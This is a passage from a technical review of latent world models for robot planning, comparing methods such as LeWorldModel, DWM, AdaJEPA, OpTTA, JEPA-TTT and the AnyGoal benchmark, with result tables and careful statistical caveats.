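These differences are large, and all three models had the same training data and encoder design. But each model predicted its own latent states, so one whose encoder dropped the unpredictable parts of the scene would get a higher score. All three also had latent states of eight numbers, whereas LeWorldModel normally has 192, which may have put it at a disadvantage. A-JEPA differs from the other two in its loss, its variances and the structure of its predictor, and no ablation on RoboNet separates their effects. Nobody used the models to control a robot. Liu and colleagues describe the link between separate variables and better rollouts on the simulated tasks only as an association.

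On a simulated two-joint arm, A-JEPA learned a causal arrow from the inner joint to the outer one. Changing the latent number for the inner joint moved both parts of the arm in the next predicted image, while changing the outer joint's number moved mainly the outer part. This is weaker evidence for learned causal direction than it looks, because A-JEPA puts its latent numbers in a fixed order and lets each depend only on itself and earlier ones. Once the inner joint had the earlier number, an arrow in the other direction was impossible.

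### Adding a causal graph to an existing model

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) inserts a module between a world model's encoder and its predictor. The module converts the latent state into variables linked by a learned graph, then converts them back. A penalty discourages loops in the graph. Where the simulator's true state is available, another loss ties the latent state to it during training. The encoder and predictor are trained first, then the module, then the predictor again.

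To test predictions about interventions, the researchers shifted an object in a simulation and calculated what would happen next. The model then had to pick the correct future from a set of candidates. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another through gravity, the module raised the average success rate of eight models from 12.4% to 23.7%, and in the best case from 11% to 41%. Across all four environments, it raised the score in 21 of 32 comparisons and lowered it in ten. The module sometimes made ordinary prediction much worse. In a simulated chemistry task, one model identified the correct future ten steps ahead 78% of the time without the module and 25% with it.

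The ablation gives the causal graph little of the credit. Ding and colleagues ran it on one of the gravity models:

| Version | Correct future after an intervention |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% |
| Full method | 31.0% |
| Full method, bypassing the causal module | 27.7% |

Bypassing the causal module still leaves about five sixths of the gain, so most of the gain probably comes from the changes in training. The same model with the module scored only 15% in the main comparison, which also suggests that training details matter a lot. The paired comparisons used a single random seed, and none of the tests involved planning.

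### What the world does on its own

A planner may not need a model that separates every variable if it can tell what its own action changed. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides each transition into a world effect, the change that would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and an action effect, the rest. If a robot pushes a block that is already sliding down a tilted table, the sliding is the world effect, and any change the push makes to that motion is the action effect.

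DWM adds a second output to an ordinary latent world model during training. The model keeps its usual prediction of the next latent state, while the new output is supposed to represent the world effect. Two extra losses shape it:

- Replacing the current action with one from another example should leave the new output unchanged, while different situations should produce different outputs.
- The new output should be at right angles to the remainder of the prediction, which represents the action effect.

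The planner never uses the second output. Any benefit comes from how the extra losses shape the encoder and the main predictor.

Zhang and colleagues added a constant force or drift to three simple simulated tasks and planned with the cross-entropy method. LeWorldModel was the base model in this comparison:

| Task | LeWorldModel, original task | LeWorldModel, with added force | DWM, with added force |
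|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 94% | 32% | 44% |
| Moving a two-joint arm | 82% | 60% | 70.7% |
| Navigating two rooms | 94% | 60% | 76.7% |

Here the researchers did measure planning, with the same data, training time and search budget for both models. Adding the losses to DINO-WM, a world model with a frozen image encoder, raised success by 10.2 percentage points on average. A simpler remedy, in which 30% of LeWorldModel's block-pushing data showed the agent doing nothing, gave a success rate of 30%, no better than before.

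The gains are less certain than they may appear in the table. Each figure averages three planning runs on 50 pairs of starts and goals. If we treat all 150 trials as independent, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of up to about six percentage points. The averages also don't show how much success would vary if the models were retrained. In the block-pushing ablation, the first loss alone gave 40% and both losses together gave 44%, a difference of two tasks out of 50.

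The held-out gravity test is even weaker evidence. After training under one strength and direction of gravity, DWM succeeded 44% of the time under two other settings, compared with 30% for LeWorldModel. But LeWorldModel succeeded only 32% of the time under the training gravity, so the change barely lowered its success rate. DWM kept its lead, but the test doesn't show that separating effects prevents a drop that would otherwise occur.

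It is also unclear whether the second output represents the world effect. The researchers confirmed that it barely responds to the action, but no loss compares it with what happens when the agent does nothing. Any summary of the situation that left out the action could satisfy the first loss.

DWM improved on LeWorldModel far more in prediction than in planning. In block pushing, its one-step error was 90% lower and its success rate was 12 percentage points higher. On a task of catching a ball in a cup, the error over a rollout fell from 0.671 to 0.089, while the success rate rose from 36.8% to 42.8%.

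Qing, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ActField*, build a similar separation into the predictor itself. Their model describes how fast the latent state changes at each instant:

rate of change = f(z, time) + G(z, time) · ψ(a)

ψ is linear and has no constant term, so only f remains when the action is zero. This ties f to the case of no action more directly than DWM's losses do. The model adds up these small changes over time to make its prediction.

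In Qing and colleagues' planning test, a fixed policy proposed several action sequences, ActField predicted the resulting images, and a vision-language model picked the most promising sequence. On ten simulated manipulation tasks with 100 trials each, this raised the success rate from 71.7% for the policy alone to 79.2%. With DINO-WM or LeWorldModel in place of ActField, the rate was only 69.5% or 61.0%, so choosing actions with a poor world model can be worse than using none. On two tasks with real robots, ActField succeeded in 26 of 40 trials and the policy alone in 23, too small a difference to be good evidence that ActField helps. Qing and colleagues also replaced the two terms with a single network, which made predicted images and object movements less accurate. They didn't measure task success for that version, and ActField has other new parts, so the separation may not be what improved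 the decisions.

### Recovering the action from its effects

The clearest planning gains come from a much simpler idea, which is to also train the model to work out the action from the latent states before and after it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add this task to LeWorldModel's training in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*. Terver and colleagues' maze planner had depended on a similar task, but Shi and colleagues explain why it helps and test how much of the benefit comes from the actions.

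Suppose a car can steer left (−1) or right (+1), equally often, and the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent state. A forward predictor can still be perfect, since it always outputs that state. But nothing in the latent states shows which way the car steered, so the best guess is 0 and the squared error is 1. In general, if the two actions have probabilities p and 1 − p, the mean squared error is at least

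p · (1 − p) · ‖a₁ − a₂‖² / (number of action dimensions).

The extra task therefore penalises an encoder for discarding differences that the agent's actions caused. It doesn't separate the variables or produce a causal graph.

The researchers varied colours and other aspects of appearance while keeping the physical movements the same. Each figure below is the average of three separately trained models, with 500 episodes per model:

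| Task | Appearances in training | LeWorldModel | With action recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 1 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Pushing a block | 24 | 9.1% | 77.2% |
| Navigating two rooms | 1 | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Navigating two rooms | 36 | 53.2% | 97.3% |
| Moving a cube | 1 | 60.9% | 71.1% |
| Moving a cube | 24 | 60.7% | 75.4% |

On a fourth task, a two-joint arm, both models always succeeded.

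In a matched comparison on block pushing, where the two models had the same design, data and planner, the full method succeeded 75.5% of the time. The ablations indicate that this success depended on the action signal. Shuffling the action labels so that they no longer matched their transitions reduced success to 9.4%. When the extra task could not adjust the encoder, success was 21.1%.

An encoder could also do well in training just by learning which actions the behaviour policy tends to take in each situation. To check for this, the researchers trained new networks to predict the action from the finished encoder's latent states. Predictions from the difference between consecutive states had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.25 for predictions from the more informative of the two states alone. The encoder had therefore learned a good deal about what the action changed.

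These tasks were all simulated, and the goal image always had the same appearance as the current scene. With appearances that weren't in the training data, success at block pushing was 13.4%, compared with 4.2% without the extra task. Learning what its actions change helped the planner handle varied training data, but it hardly helped with scenes that looked new.

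## Planning when the scene or the physics changes

Many world models share LeWorldModel's weakness with unfamiliar scenes, and changing the colour of a single object can be enough to expose it. In most tests, the model's weights are frozen once training ends. Several recent methods keep training the model while the agent acts, which lets it adjust to some changes, but only after they have caused errors.

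### Success near the training data

Maes and colleagues used their stable-worldmodel platform to compare five systems on Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block. All five learned from the same recordings of an expert. Each test started the simulator from one frame of a recording and used the frame 25 steps later as the goal image. The agent had 50 steps to reach the goal, twice as many as the expert had taken.

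LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM all plan in a latent world model with the cross-entropy method. TD-MPC2 also plans in a latent world model, but it learns from rewards and has a policy that proposes actions to the planner. The fifth system is an imitation learner with no world model. It takes the current image and the goal image and predicts the action the expert would take. In a second task, OGBench Cube, a simulated robot arm moves a cube.

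| System | Push-T | OGBench Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | 12% | 4% |

Each figure comes from 50 test runs. LeWorldModel's lead over imitation on Push-T is unlikely to be due to chance. On the cube task, imitation leads LeWorldModel by only about one and a half standard errors, and DINO-WM leads imitation by one run out of 50.

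TD-MPC2's low scores are an example of a planner causing its own distribution shift. Maes and colleagues suspect that its policy proposes actions unlike the expert's, for which the predictor's forecasts are wrong. A plot supports this explanation, since the latent states that TD-MPC2's policy reaches soon leave the region that the expert data cover. On nine control tasks where TD-MPC2 could collect its own data, the same code roughly matched or beat a standard method that has no world model.

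### Changing one colour

In the tests of changed scenes, LeWorldModel succeeds 50.8% of the time before anything is changed, compared with 94% in the first comparison. The difference is that the researchers took these starts and goals from recordings of an agent that acted at random, which presumably left the disc and block in arrangements that are rare in the expert's recordings. DINO-WM's success rate also fell, from 92% to 20%, before the scene's appearance or physics changed.

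The researchers then changed one feature at a time. These are some of the results:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the disc | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the canvas | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the disc | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the disc | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
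| Position of the green T | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Velocity of the disc | 16% | 16% | 14% |

A new colour doesn't affect how the disc moves, so the encoder is at fault. More surprisingly, moving the green T cut PLDM's success by almost two thirds. In this version of Push-T, the goal image sets the target and the green T on the canvas is only a landmark, so moving it doesn't change how the disc has to push the block.

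DINO-WM's success rate fell only slightly when the disc or block changed colour. Training its encoder on a large collection of other images may have helped, but DINO-WM was already failing four times out of five before the change, so its success rate had less room to fall.

Maes and colleagues also varied the canvas colour gradually. LeWorldModel still did well on near-white and green canvases but failed on strong reds, blues and purples. They suggest the model had learned particular contrasts between objects and background instead of the geometry of the task. Adding a few distracting squares to the image did little harm, but success dropped quickly as the number grew.

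The planner in these tests carried out all 25 steps of a plan before looking at the scene again, so it made only two plans per run. Model-predictive control offers less protection when the agent replans so rarely, and more frequent planning might have prevented some of the failures.

### Accurate predictions and good plans

The same study found the overlap described earlier between the prediction errors of successful and failed plans. The overlap appeared for both LeWorldModel and PLDM, even though average error rose as the researchers moved from expert recordings to random ones and then changed every feature of the scene.

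The overlap makes sense because a planner only needs to rank plans correctly. If one plan really ends 5 cm from the goal and another 6 cm, a planner whose model adds 10 cm to both distances will still choose the better plan. But if the model overestimates the first distance by 1 cm and underestimates the second by 1 cm, it predicts 6 cm and 5 cm, and the planner chooses the worse plan.

Terver, Yang and colleagues also found that models could predict many steps faithfully and still fail at planning (*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, 2025). They started from DINO-WM and varied one part of the system at a time, using simulated navigation and manipulation tasks and recordings of real robot arms.

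The cross-entropy method with a squared distance to the goal worked best overall. Gradient-based planners did well on simple reaching tasks, where moving straight towards the goal usually works. They did very poorly on navigation tasks, where the agent may first have to move away from the goal to get around a wall.

Models given one past frame did much worse than models given two, because a single frame shows where objects are but not how fast they are moving. Readings of the robot's joint positions also helped. Without them, an arm would get close to the goal and then oscillate around it, because the encoder represents images of nearby positions almost identically.

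Training on longer rollouts makes a model more robust to its own errors but less accurate over a single step. The best rollout length was two steps for models trained in simulation and six for models trained on real robot footage. Larger networks helped only with the real footage.

The researchers also tested a large change of setting by training models on footage of real robots and using them, without further training, to control a simulated arm. Their best model succeeded in 25% of reaching tasks and 31% of placing tasks. More training data clearly brought its plans closer to the recorded actions in real videos, but the benefit in the simulator was less clear, which Terver and colleagues attribute to the gap between the two settings. The score on real videos measures only agreement with recorded actions, since no robot carried out the plans.

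### Planning compared with methods that have no model

Maes and colleagues tested neither imitation nor TD-MPC2 on the changed scenes, so the stable-worldmodel results do not show whether planning handles change better than imitation does.

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced PLDM for agents that learn from recorded states and actions without rewards, then have to perform a variety of tasks, possibly in an environment with a different layout. According to Terver and colleagues, planning with PLDM generalised better on two-dimensional navigation tasks than goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains a policy that takes the goal as an input. The advantage was greatest when the training data contained poor routes.

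Planning can produce a good route by combining parts of poor ones, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recorded route goes from the kitchen to the hall and then wanders off, while another goes from the hall to the bedroom. Neither shows how to get from the kitchen to the bedroom, but a predictor that has learned the individual steps lets a planner join the two useful parts.

On the cube task, imitation did at least as well as two of the three latent planners, possibly because its training data came from experts doing much the same thing as in the test. A planner seems more useful when the recordings are poor or the layout is new, while imitation may be enough when good demonstrations closely match the task. This interpretation is tentative and rests on two small sets of results. Sobal and colleagues also studied only deterministic environments, in which an action in a given state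 always has the same result.

### Updating the model after each action

A frozen model repeats its mistakes even when the agent's own observations contradict them. In adaptive control, engineers have long used such observations to update the model during operation. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, apply this idea to latent world models. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. The planner finds an action sequence with the current model.
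2. The agent executes the first part of it, usually five environment steps.
3. The encoder turns the new observation into a latent state, which becomes the target for the prediction the model should have made.
4. A store of the five most recent transitions takes in the new one.
5. The training algorithm makes one small adjustment to the last layers of the encoder and predictor, reducing the prediction error on the stored transitions.
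6. The planner plans again with the adjusted model.

The method needs no rewards or demonstrations. In one comparison, the update added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning. When an episode ends, the model returns to its original weights.

The researchers tested new block shapes, corrupted images, altered physics and new maze layouts, all in simulation. They trained one model on four block shapes and tested it on three others, where updating nearly doubled the success rate. Updating also helped with blurred, noisy and dark images. It helped less when the block was changed to red, probably because the model used colour to distinguish the block from the green landmark.

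In the mazes, the frozen model already coped well with altered physics. These are the success rates with the cross-entropy method:

| Maze | Frozen | Updating the last predictor layer | Updating the first predictor layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Mass cut to a fifth | 82.0% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| Damping 20 times higher | 76.0% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| New layouts | 49.3% | 55.3% | 70.7% |

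Both versions also updated the end of the encoder. With 150 episodes per figure, the gains under altered mass and damping could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the frozen model handled these changes because its input included three frames of history, from which it could infer the agent's motion. Frequent replanning should also help, because if a push moves the agent less far than expected, the next plan can push again. LeWorldModel's performance also fell only slightly in the held-out gravity test.

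On the new layouts, the choice of which layer to update made a large difference, and the best layer depended on the kind of change. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would not know in advance which one to update.

AdaJEPA's updates can partly make up for a lack of training data, so some of their benefit doesn't depend on a change in the scene or physics. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape succeeded on that shape 28.1% of the time while frozen and 60.8% with updates. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached only 43.5%.

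### An update that favours success

A model that learns only from the agent's own actions can remain wrong about actions the agent never tries. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a door is locked. The planner always takes a longer route, and the model becomes very accurate about that route. But the agent never tries the door, so no new data corrects the mistake.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this by making the model optimistic. Their method, OpTTA, uses the same loop as AdaJEPA but changes the loss:

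loss = prediction error + α × average distance to the goal in imagined plans

The second term adjusts the predictor so that the 200 action sequences from the planner's last round of search appear to end closer to the goal, without changing the actions. The prediction error keeps the model from drifting too far from what the agent has observed, while α controls the strength of the optimism. The method raises α from zero over the episode and rescales it so that neither term overwhelms the other. The idea comes from a 1982 method by Kumar and Becker for controlling systems with unknown dynamics.

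The agent tries the plan. If the optimism is correct, the agent reaches the goal; otherwise, it uses the failure to correct the model.

These are the success rates within 30 rounds of planning when each method updates only the predictor. The last five rows use a model whose training straightens its latent trajectories to make planning easier:

| Task and change | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
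| LeWorldModel, Push-T, corrupted images | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| LeWorldModel, two-joint arm, corrupted images | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms, corrupted images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, corrupted images | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Straightened model, Push-T, corrupted images | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Straightened model, Push-T, new colours | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
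| Straightened model, new block shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Straightened model, maze, new mass or damping | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Straightened model, Push-T, no change | 68.4% | 81.6% | 91.6% |

Across the eight rows where the scene or physics changed, OpTTA raised success by an average of 13.5 percentage points over the frozen model, and AdaJEPA raised it by 6.9. Both methods lowered success in the two-room task, and Mete and colleagues do not know why. OpTTA also failed when the block turned red, raising success only from 16% to 18%, which the average for new colours does not show.

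As the last row shows, OpTTA gained 23 points on Push-T when nothing was changed, compared with 26 when the images were corrupted, so much of its benefit there may come from correcting faults the model already had. The optimism also seems to matter. When the researchers reversed the sign of the second term, making the model slightly pessimistic, success fell below AdaJEPA's in both cases they tried.

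### Keeping the updates between episodes

At the end of each episode, AdaJEPA and OpTTA discard everything they have learned. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the updated predictor and all the stored data for the next episode. The encoder stays frozen, so the method isn't meant for changes in appearance. The planner scores predicted latent states with a small network that learned, before the change, how much progress each state represents, so it doesn't need a goal image.

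The researchers made two drastic changes to the physics in each of four simulated tasks. In Push-T, for example, a command to move right might move the disc up. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure task progress. PPO, a reinforcement learning method without a world model, continued learning for the same 500 episodes as JEPA-TTT but, unlike JEPA-TTT, received the true rewards.

| Task and change | Frozen, original physics | Frozen, new physics | PPO | AdaJEPA | JEPA-TTT |
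|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, commands turned by 90° | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Push-T, block's movement turned by 90° | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Two rooms, turn depends on horizontal position | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Two rooms, turn depends on both coordinates | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two-joint arm, first pattern of altered commands | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
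| Two-joint arm, second pattern | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Reaching above a cube, commands interfere | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Reaching above a cube, commands delayed and swapped | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The PPO and JEPA-TTT columns show the best result from ten evaluations during the 500 episodes, which favors methods that change over time. Averaged over all 500 episodes, JEPA-TTT scored 0.57, still about twice the frozen model's 0.27.

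Replanning can't compensate for changes like these as easily as for a lighter or heavier agent. If a command moves the agent sideways, a planner using a frozen model will choose the same command again from the new position. AdaJEPA's scores show that a few updates within one episode aren't enough either. In a separate comparison with the same number of updates, keeping the updates between episodes gave an average best score of 0.73, compared with 0.29 when the predictor was reset for each episode.

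PPO did better than the frozen world model on four of the eight changes and worse on the other four. A world model therefore gave no clear advantage under these changes unless it kept learning. But PPO represents model-free methods poorly here, because it usually needs far more experience. On three of the tasks, the 500 episodes amounted to about 1% of the steps it had already trained on.

JEPA-TTT's prediction error fell by 83% on average, which is consistent with better predictions leading to better plans. The Push-T scores call for some caution, because the frozen model scored only 0.27 under the original physics and never fully completed the task. JEPA-TTT scored much higher than that under the new physics, so recovering from the change can't fully explain its improvement.

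### Learning only after the mistake

All three methods correct a prediction only after the agent has acted on it. Suppose a car meets ice for the first time. The model predicts that braking 20 metres before an obstacle will stop the car in time, so the planner waits until then to brake, and the car slides into the obstacle. AdaJEPA could use data from the collision in the next round of planning, and JEPA-TTT could retain what the model learned for later trips, but neither could have prevented the first crash.

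The benchmarks do not penalize mistakes that the agent later corrects. A disc that pushes a block the wrong way can push it back, and success in the thirtieth round of planning counts as much as success in the first. All three studies measured task success or progress, not safety violations. JEPA-TTT also improved over hundreds of episodes in which the agent could fail without consequences.

OpTTA's optimism could increase risk where failures are dangerous, because the method deliberately makes untested plans look more promising and relies on their failures to correct the model. This is a reasonable way to explore a maze, but a car that underestimated its stopping distance in the same way would be more likely to crash.

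Updating also changes the model that engineers tested before deployment. Zhang and colleagues warn that JEPA-TTT may make a model worse at predicting the original physics. A car that had adapted to ice, for example, might brake badly on a dry road. The researchers did not test a return to the original physics, but when they continued training without changing the physics, the average score on the two-joint arm fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.94.

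An agent could discover some changes through harmless actions. A driver who suspects ice can brake gently on an empty stretch of road, and a world model could learn from the same test. The planners in these studies don't favour such tests, because they choose actions only by predicted progress towards the goal.

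## New goals in familiar surroundings

A world model can fail when given a new goal, even if the scene and the physics stay the same. Nam and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, trained on expert recordings of Push-T, and it reached 85% of the goals taken from that task. They then set a task that looks easier, moving the disc to a corner without touching the block, and success fell to 27%. The recordings often show the disc crossing empty canvas, but nearly always on its way to the block.

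### How a model comes to ignore the action

A predictor can take the action as an input and still end up as a descriptive predictor. The transition averaged over the behaviour policy was

T^π(next | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(next | s, a).

If the expert always takes the same action, a*, in state s, only one term of the sum remains:

T^π(next | s) = T(next | s, a*).

As Nam and colleagues point out, a model that outputs T^π for every action then makes no errors on the recordings. Given a different action, it still predicts what would have happened if the expert had acted as usual.

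Real experts are less consistent, but a little variety doesn't help much. Suppose the disc is to the left of the block, and the expert moves it one unit right 98% of the time and one unit left 2% of the time. A model that ignores the action minimises its squared error by always predicting a move of 0.96 units to the right, with an average squared error of about 0.08. If a planner evaluates a move to the left, the squared error is 1.96², or about 3.84, 49 times as large. Using the action would lower the training loss by at most 0.08, so the network may never learn to use it.

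This problem can arise without a hidden confounder. The recordings may contain everything that influenced the expert but still lack the combinations that a new goal requires.

### Familiar parts in rare combinations

The AnyGoal benchmark tests for this with eight variants of four simulated tasks. In one task, Insert-Peg, an arm must put a peg into a slot.

| Original task | Variant | What the agent has to do |
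|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | TR-Route | Follow a triangular route instead of heading for the doorway |
| Push-T | Avoid-T | Move the disc to a corner without touching the block |
| Push-T | Stack-T | Push the block onto the green T at an angle that makes a plus sign |
| Push-T | Anti-goal | Push the block away from the green T and towards a corner |
| Insert-Peg | Avoid-Peg | Move the arm around the box without touching the peg |
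| Insert-Peg | Extract-Peg | Pull the peg out and put it somewhere else |
| Cube | Cube-Hop | Move the gripper between points and leave the cube alone |
| Cube | Cube-Diagonal | Pick up the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces |

Four of the variants need no contact with an object, and the other four depend on it.

Nam and colleagues checked each factor, such as the block's position or the action, against the original recordings. A factor passed if it met three conditions:

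- At least 99% of its values in the variant lay within the range of the training values. This check did not apply to angles that wrap around.
- At least 95% were no further from the training average, allowing for the spread of the data, than the 99th percentile of training values.
- At least 95% fell where the training data were at least as dense as at their own 1st percentile.

Every factor in every variant passed. A separate test combined the action and all the state factors into one list, with seven numbers for Push-T and 33 for Insert-Peg, and measured the share of each variant's lists that fell in well-covered regions. A low share means the combinations are rare even though the parts are familiar.

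Cube-Diagonal is a borderline case under this definition. The gripper's angle and the cube's angle are each familiar, but gripping a cube by its edges produces a kind of contact that the training data lack. A model could predict the outcome of an ordinary grip perfectly and still have no basis for predicting this one.

### Predictors that know the true state

To separate errors in the dynamics from errors in the encoder, Nam and colleagues trained three predictors on the simulator's record of positions and angles. They also tested five models that work from images: LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, both discussed earlier; SMWM, which is trained so that the agent's action can be inferred from its latent states (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026, *Sensorimotor World Models*); and DriftWorld and IRASim, which generate future images.

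All of them trained only on the original tasks. The table gives planning success in percent. Its first column shows results for a predictor that has LeWorldModel's design but receives the true state.

| Task | True state | LeWorldModel | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| TR-Route | 100 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 |
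| Push-T | 93 | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 |
| Avoid-T | 100 | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack-T | 71 | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 |
| Anti-goal | 81 | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 |
| Insert-Peg | 74 | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 |
| Avoid-Peg | 92 | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 |
| Extract-Peg | 17 | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| Cube | 30 | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 |
| Cube-Hop | 95 | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 19 | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 |

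The percentages appear to come from 150 runs each, so a difference of less than about ten points could be due to chance.

When the predictor was given the true state, planning success held steady or improved on all four contact-free variants and fell on all four that involve contact. The other two true-state predictors followed the same pattern, so encoder errors can't fully explain the failures.

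Prediction errors rose much more sharply than planning success fell. Over one prediction step, the errors of the three true-state predictors were 70 to 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T. The 476-fold increase accompanied a drop in planning success from 93% to 71%. On Cube-Diagonal, the errors of two of the predictors were about 1,000 times as large as on the original task. The third predictor's error fell, but on the original task it had already been about 1,000 times as large as the other two's. The multiples are so large partly because the original errors were tiny.

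The true-state predictor's error over 25 steps was 32 times as large on Cube-Hop as on the original Cube task, but its success rate rose from 30% to 95%. Moving a gripper through the air is easier than moving a cube, which requires contact and leaves fewer workable plans. Many different paths through the air reach the goal, so a planner can succeed even when the exact path is poorly predicted.

The drops on the contact tasks are also hard to interpret, because pulling out a peg may be harder than inserting one. Without models trained on the variants, we can't tell how much of each drop comes from the missing combinations and how much from the difficulty of the task.

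### Models that work from images

Image-based models have an additional problem, because familiar objects in a new arrangement make an unfamiliar picture. On Avoid-T, all three true-state predictors succeeded at least 99% of the time, while LeWorldModel succeeded 27% of the time, DINO-WM 11%, and the two image generators never succeeded. But using images did not worsen results on every task. DINO-WM improved from 60% to 89% on Cube-Hop, and on Extract-Peg two of the three true-state predictors declined more than any image-based model.

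The two-room maze is the cleanest comparison because only the agent moves, so every image in TR-Route resembles one from training. Over 25 steps, all five image-based models predicted TR-Route better than the original task, with error 6% lower for LeWorldModel and 99% lower for DriftWorld. Yet planning success fell by 9 percentage points for LeWorldModel, 17 for DriftWorld and 14 for IRASim, while the other two models stayed at 100%.

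Nam and colleagues suggest that the latent space may distort differences between states that matter for planning. The reason may be simpler for DriftWorld and IRASim, whose planner compares the predicted image with the goal image pixel by pixel. If a small dot doesn't overlap the goal, its distance from the goal hardly affects that comparison.

### Swapping the action

Nam and colleagues also looked for direct signs that a model was ignoring its action input. They held a training state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed:

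sensitivity(s) = average over a′ of ‖ φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′) ‖

Here a is the recorded action, a′ is a replacement, and φ is the representation. For LeWorldModel's design, the researchers averaged the measure over the predictor's layers. All the replacements were kinds of actions found in the data. For the peg task, where an action is a set of five motor commands, the researchers chose nine actions that moved the hand to points on an evenly spaced grid.

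Sensitivity was lower where the goal tightly constrained what the expert did. In the maze, the expert's movements converge on the doorway, and in Push-T, the disc approaches the block before pushing it. The other two tasks showed similar drops. We would expect this if the model had partly learned to forecast the expert's behaviour instead of the effect of the action.

The evidence is only suggestive, because low sensitivity to actions can also be correct. In a doorway, for example, walls limit the effect of a sideways move. Comparing the model's response with the true response in the simulator would show whether the low sensitivity is an error.

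### When new combinations need no extrapolation

Covering every combination of states and actions is impossible in most environments. Nam and colleagues describe a condition under which it is also unnecessary. Let each factor of the next state depend on only a few inputs:

next zₖ = Tₖ,ᵣ(uₖ)

Here zₖ is one factor of the true state, such as the disc's position, and uₖ contains the few state factors and action components that affect it. The label r is the current regime, such as free motion, contact or grasping. If the training data cover every value of uₖ that the new task produces in each regime, the model never has to extrapolate, even when the full combination of state and action is new.

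In free space, the disc's next position depends on its current position and the action, but not on the block. Expert recordings may show the disc moving left from the centre of the canvas when the block is on the left, and right when the block is on the right. A model that has learned that the block is irrelevant in free space can predict the disc moving away from the block, even if no recording shows that.

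Ten factors that each take ten values have 10¹⁰ combinations. If each factor's next value depends on only two of the ten, the number falls to 100 local combinations per factor, or 1,000 in all.

The proof also shows that if the model's error in factor k is at most εₖ whenever its inputs are covered, the total error is at most √(Σ εₖ²). For example, four factors with errors of up to 0.01 each give a total error of at most 0.02.

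Contact makes the condition harder to meet because the block's next position depends on where the disc touches it, the block's angle and the direction of the push together. Stack-T may require pushes on sides of the block that the expert rarely touched, in which case even the local inputs are new. The proposition also assumes that the trained model has learned the right local rules and can identify the current regime. Nam and colleagues present it as an illustration of sufficient conditions. Expert recordings alone may not be enough to learn such rules.

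### Accurate predictions, wrong rankings

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives one reason why a low average error isn't enough for planning. For a single step in a deterministic environment, it bounds how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one:

planning regret ≤ 2c · maxₐ √(prediction error for action a),

where c is a constant. The maximum matters because a planner can choose any action, including the one that the model predicts worst. In the disc example, the average error of 0.08 says little about a planner that might move left. For a plan of several steps, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

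Good predictions for every action would still leave the cost function as a source of error. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, ask whether the distance to the goal in latent space ranks plans in the same order as the real distance. Suppose that the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between μ and L, and that the predicted end of each plan is off by at most ε. Then

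μ · real distance − ε ≤ latent distance ≤ L · real distance + ε.

With μ = 1, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, a plan that actually ends 2 cm from the goal can have a latent distance of up to 3.5, so only plans that end more than 4 cm away are certain to rank below it. An encoder can therefore preserve all the information about the scene and still produce latent distances that rank plans poorly.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues ran 64 random plans in both the model and the simulator for each of 30 pairs of starts and goals in Push-T. The rank correlation between the two distances was 0.28 for LeWorldModel, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Training the latent states so that the action could be recovered from them raised the correlation to 0.42, but the R² values for simple readouts of the physical state and other quantities stayed within 0.03 of each other.

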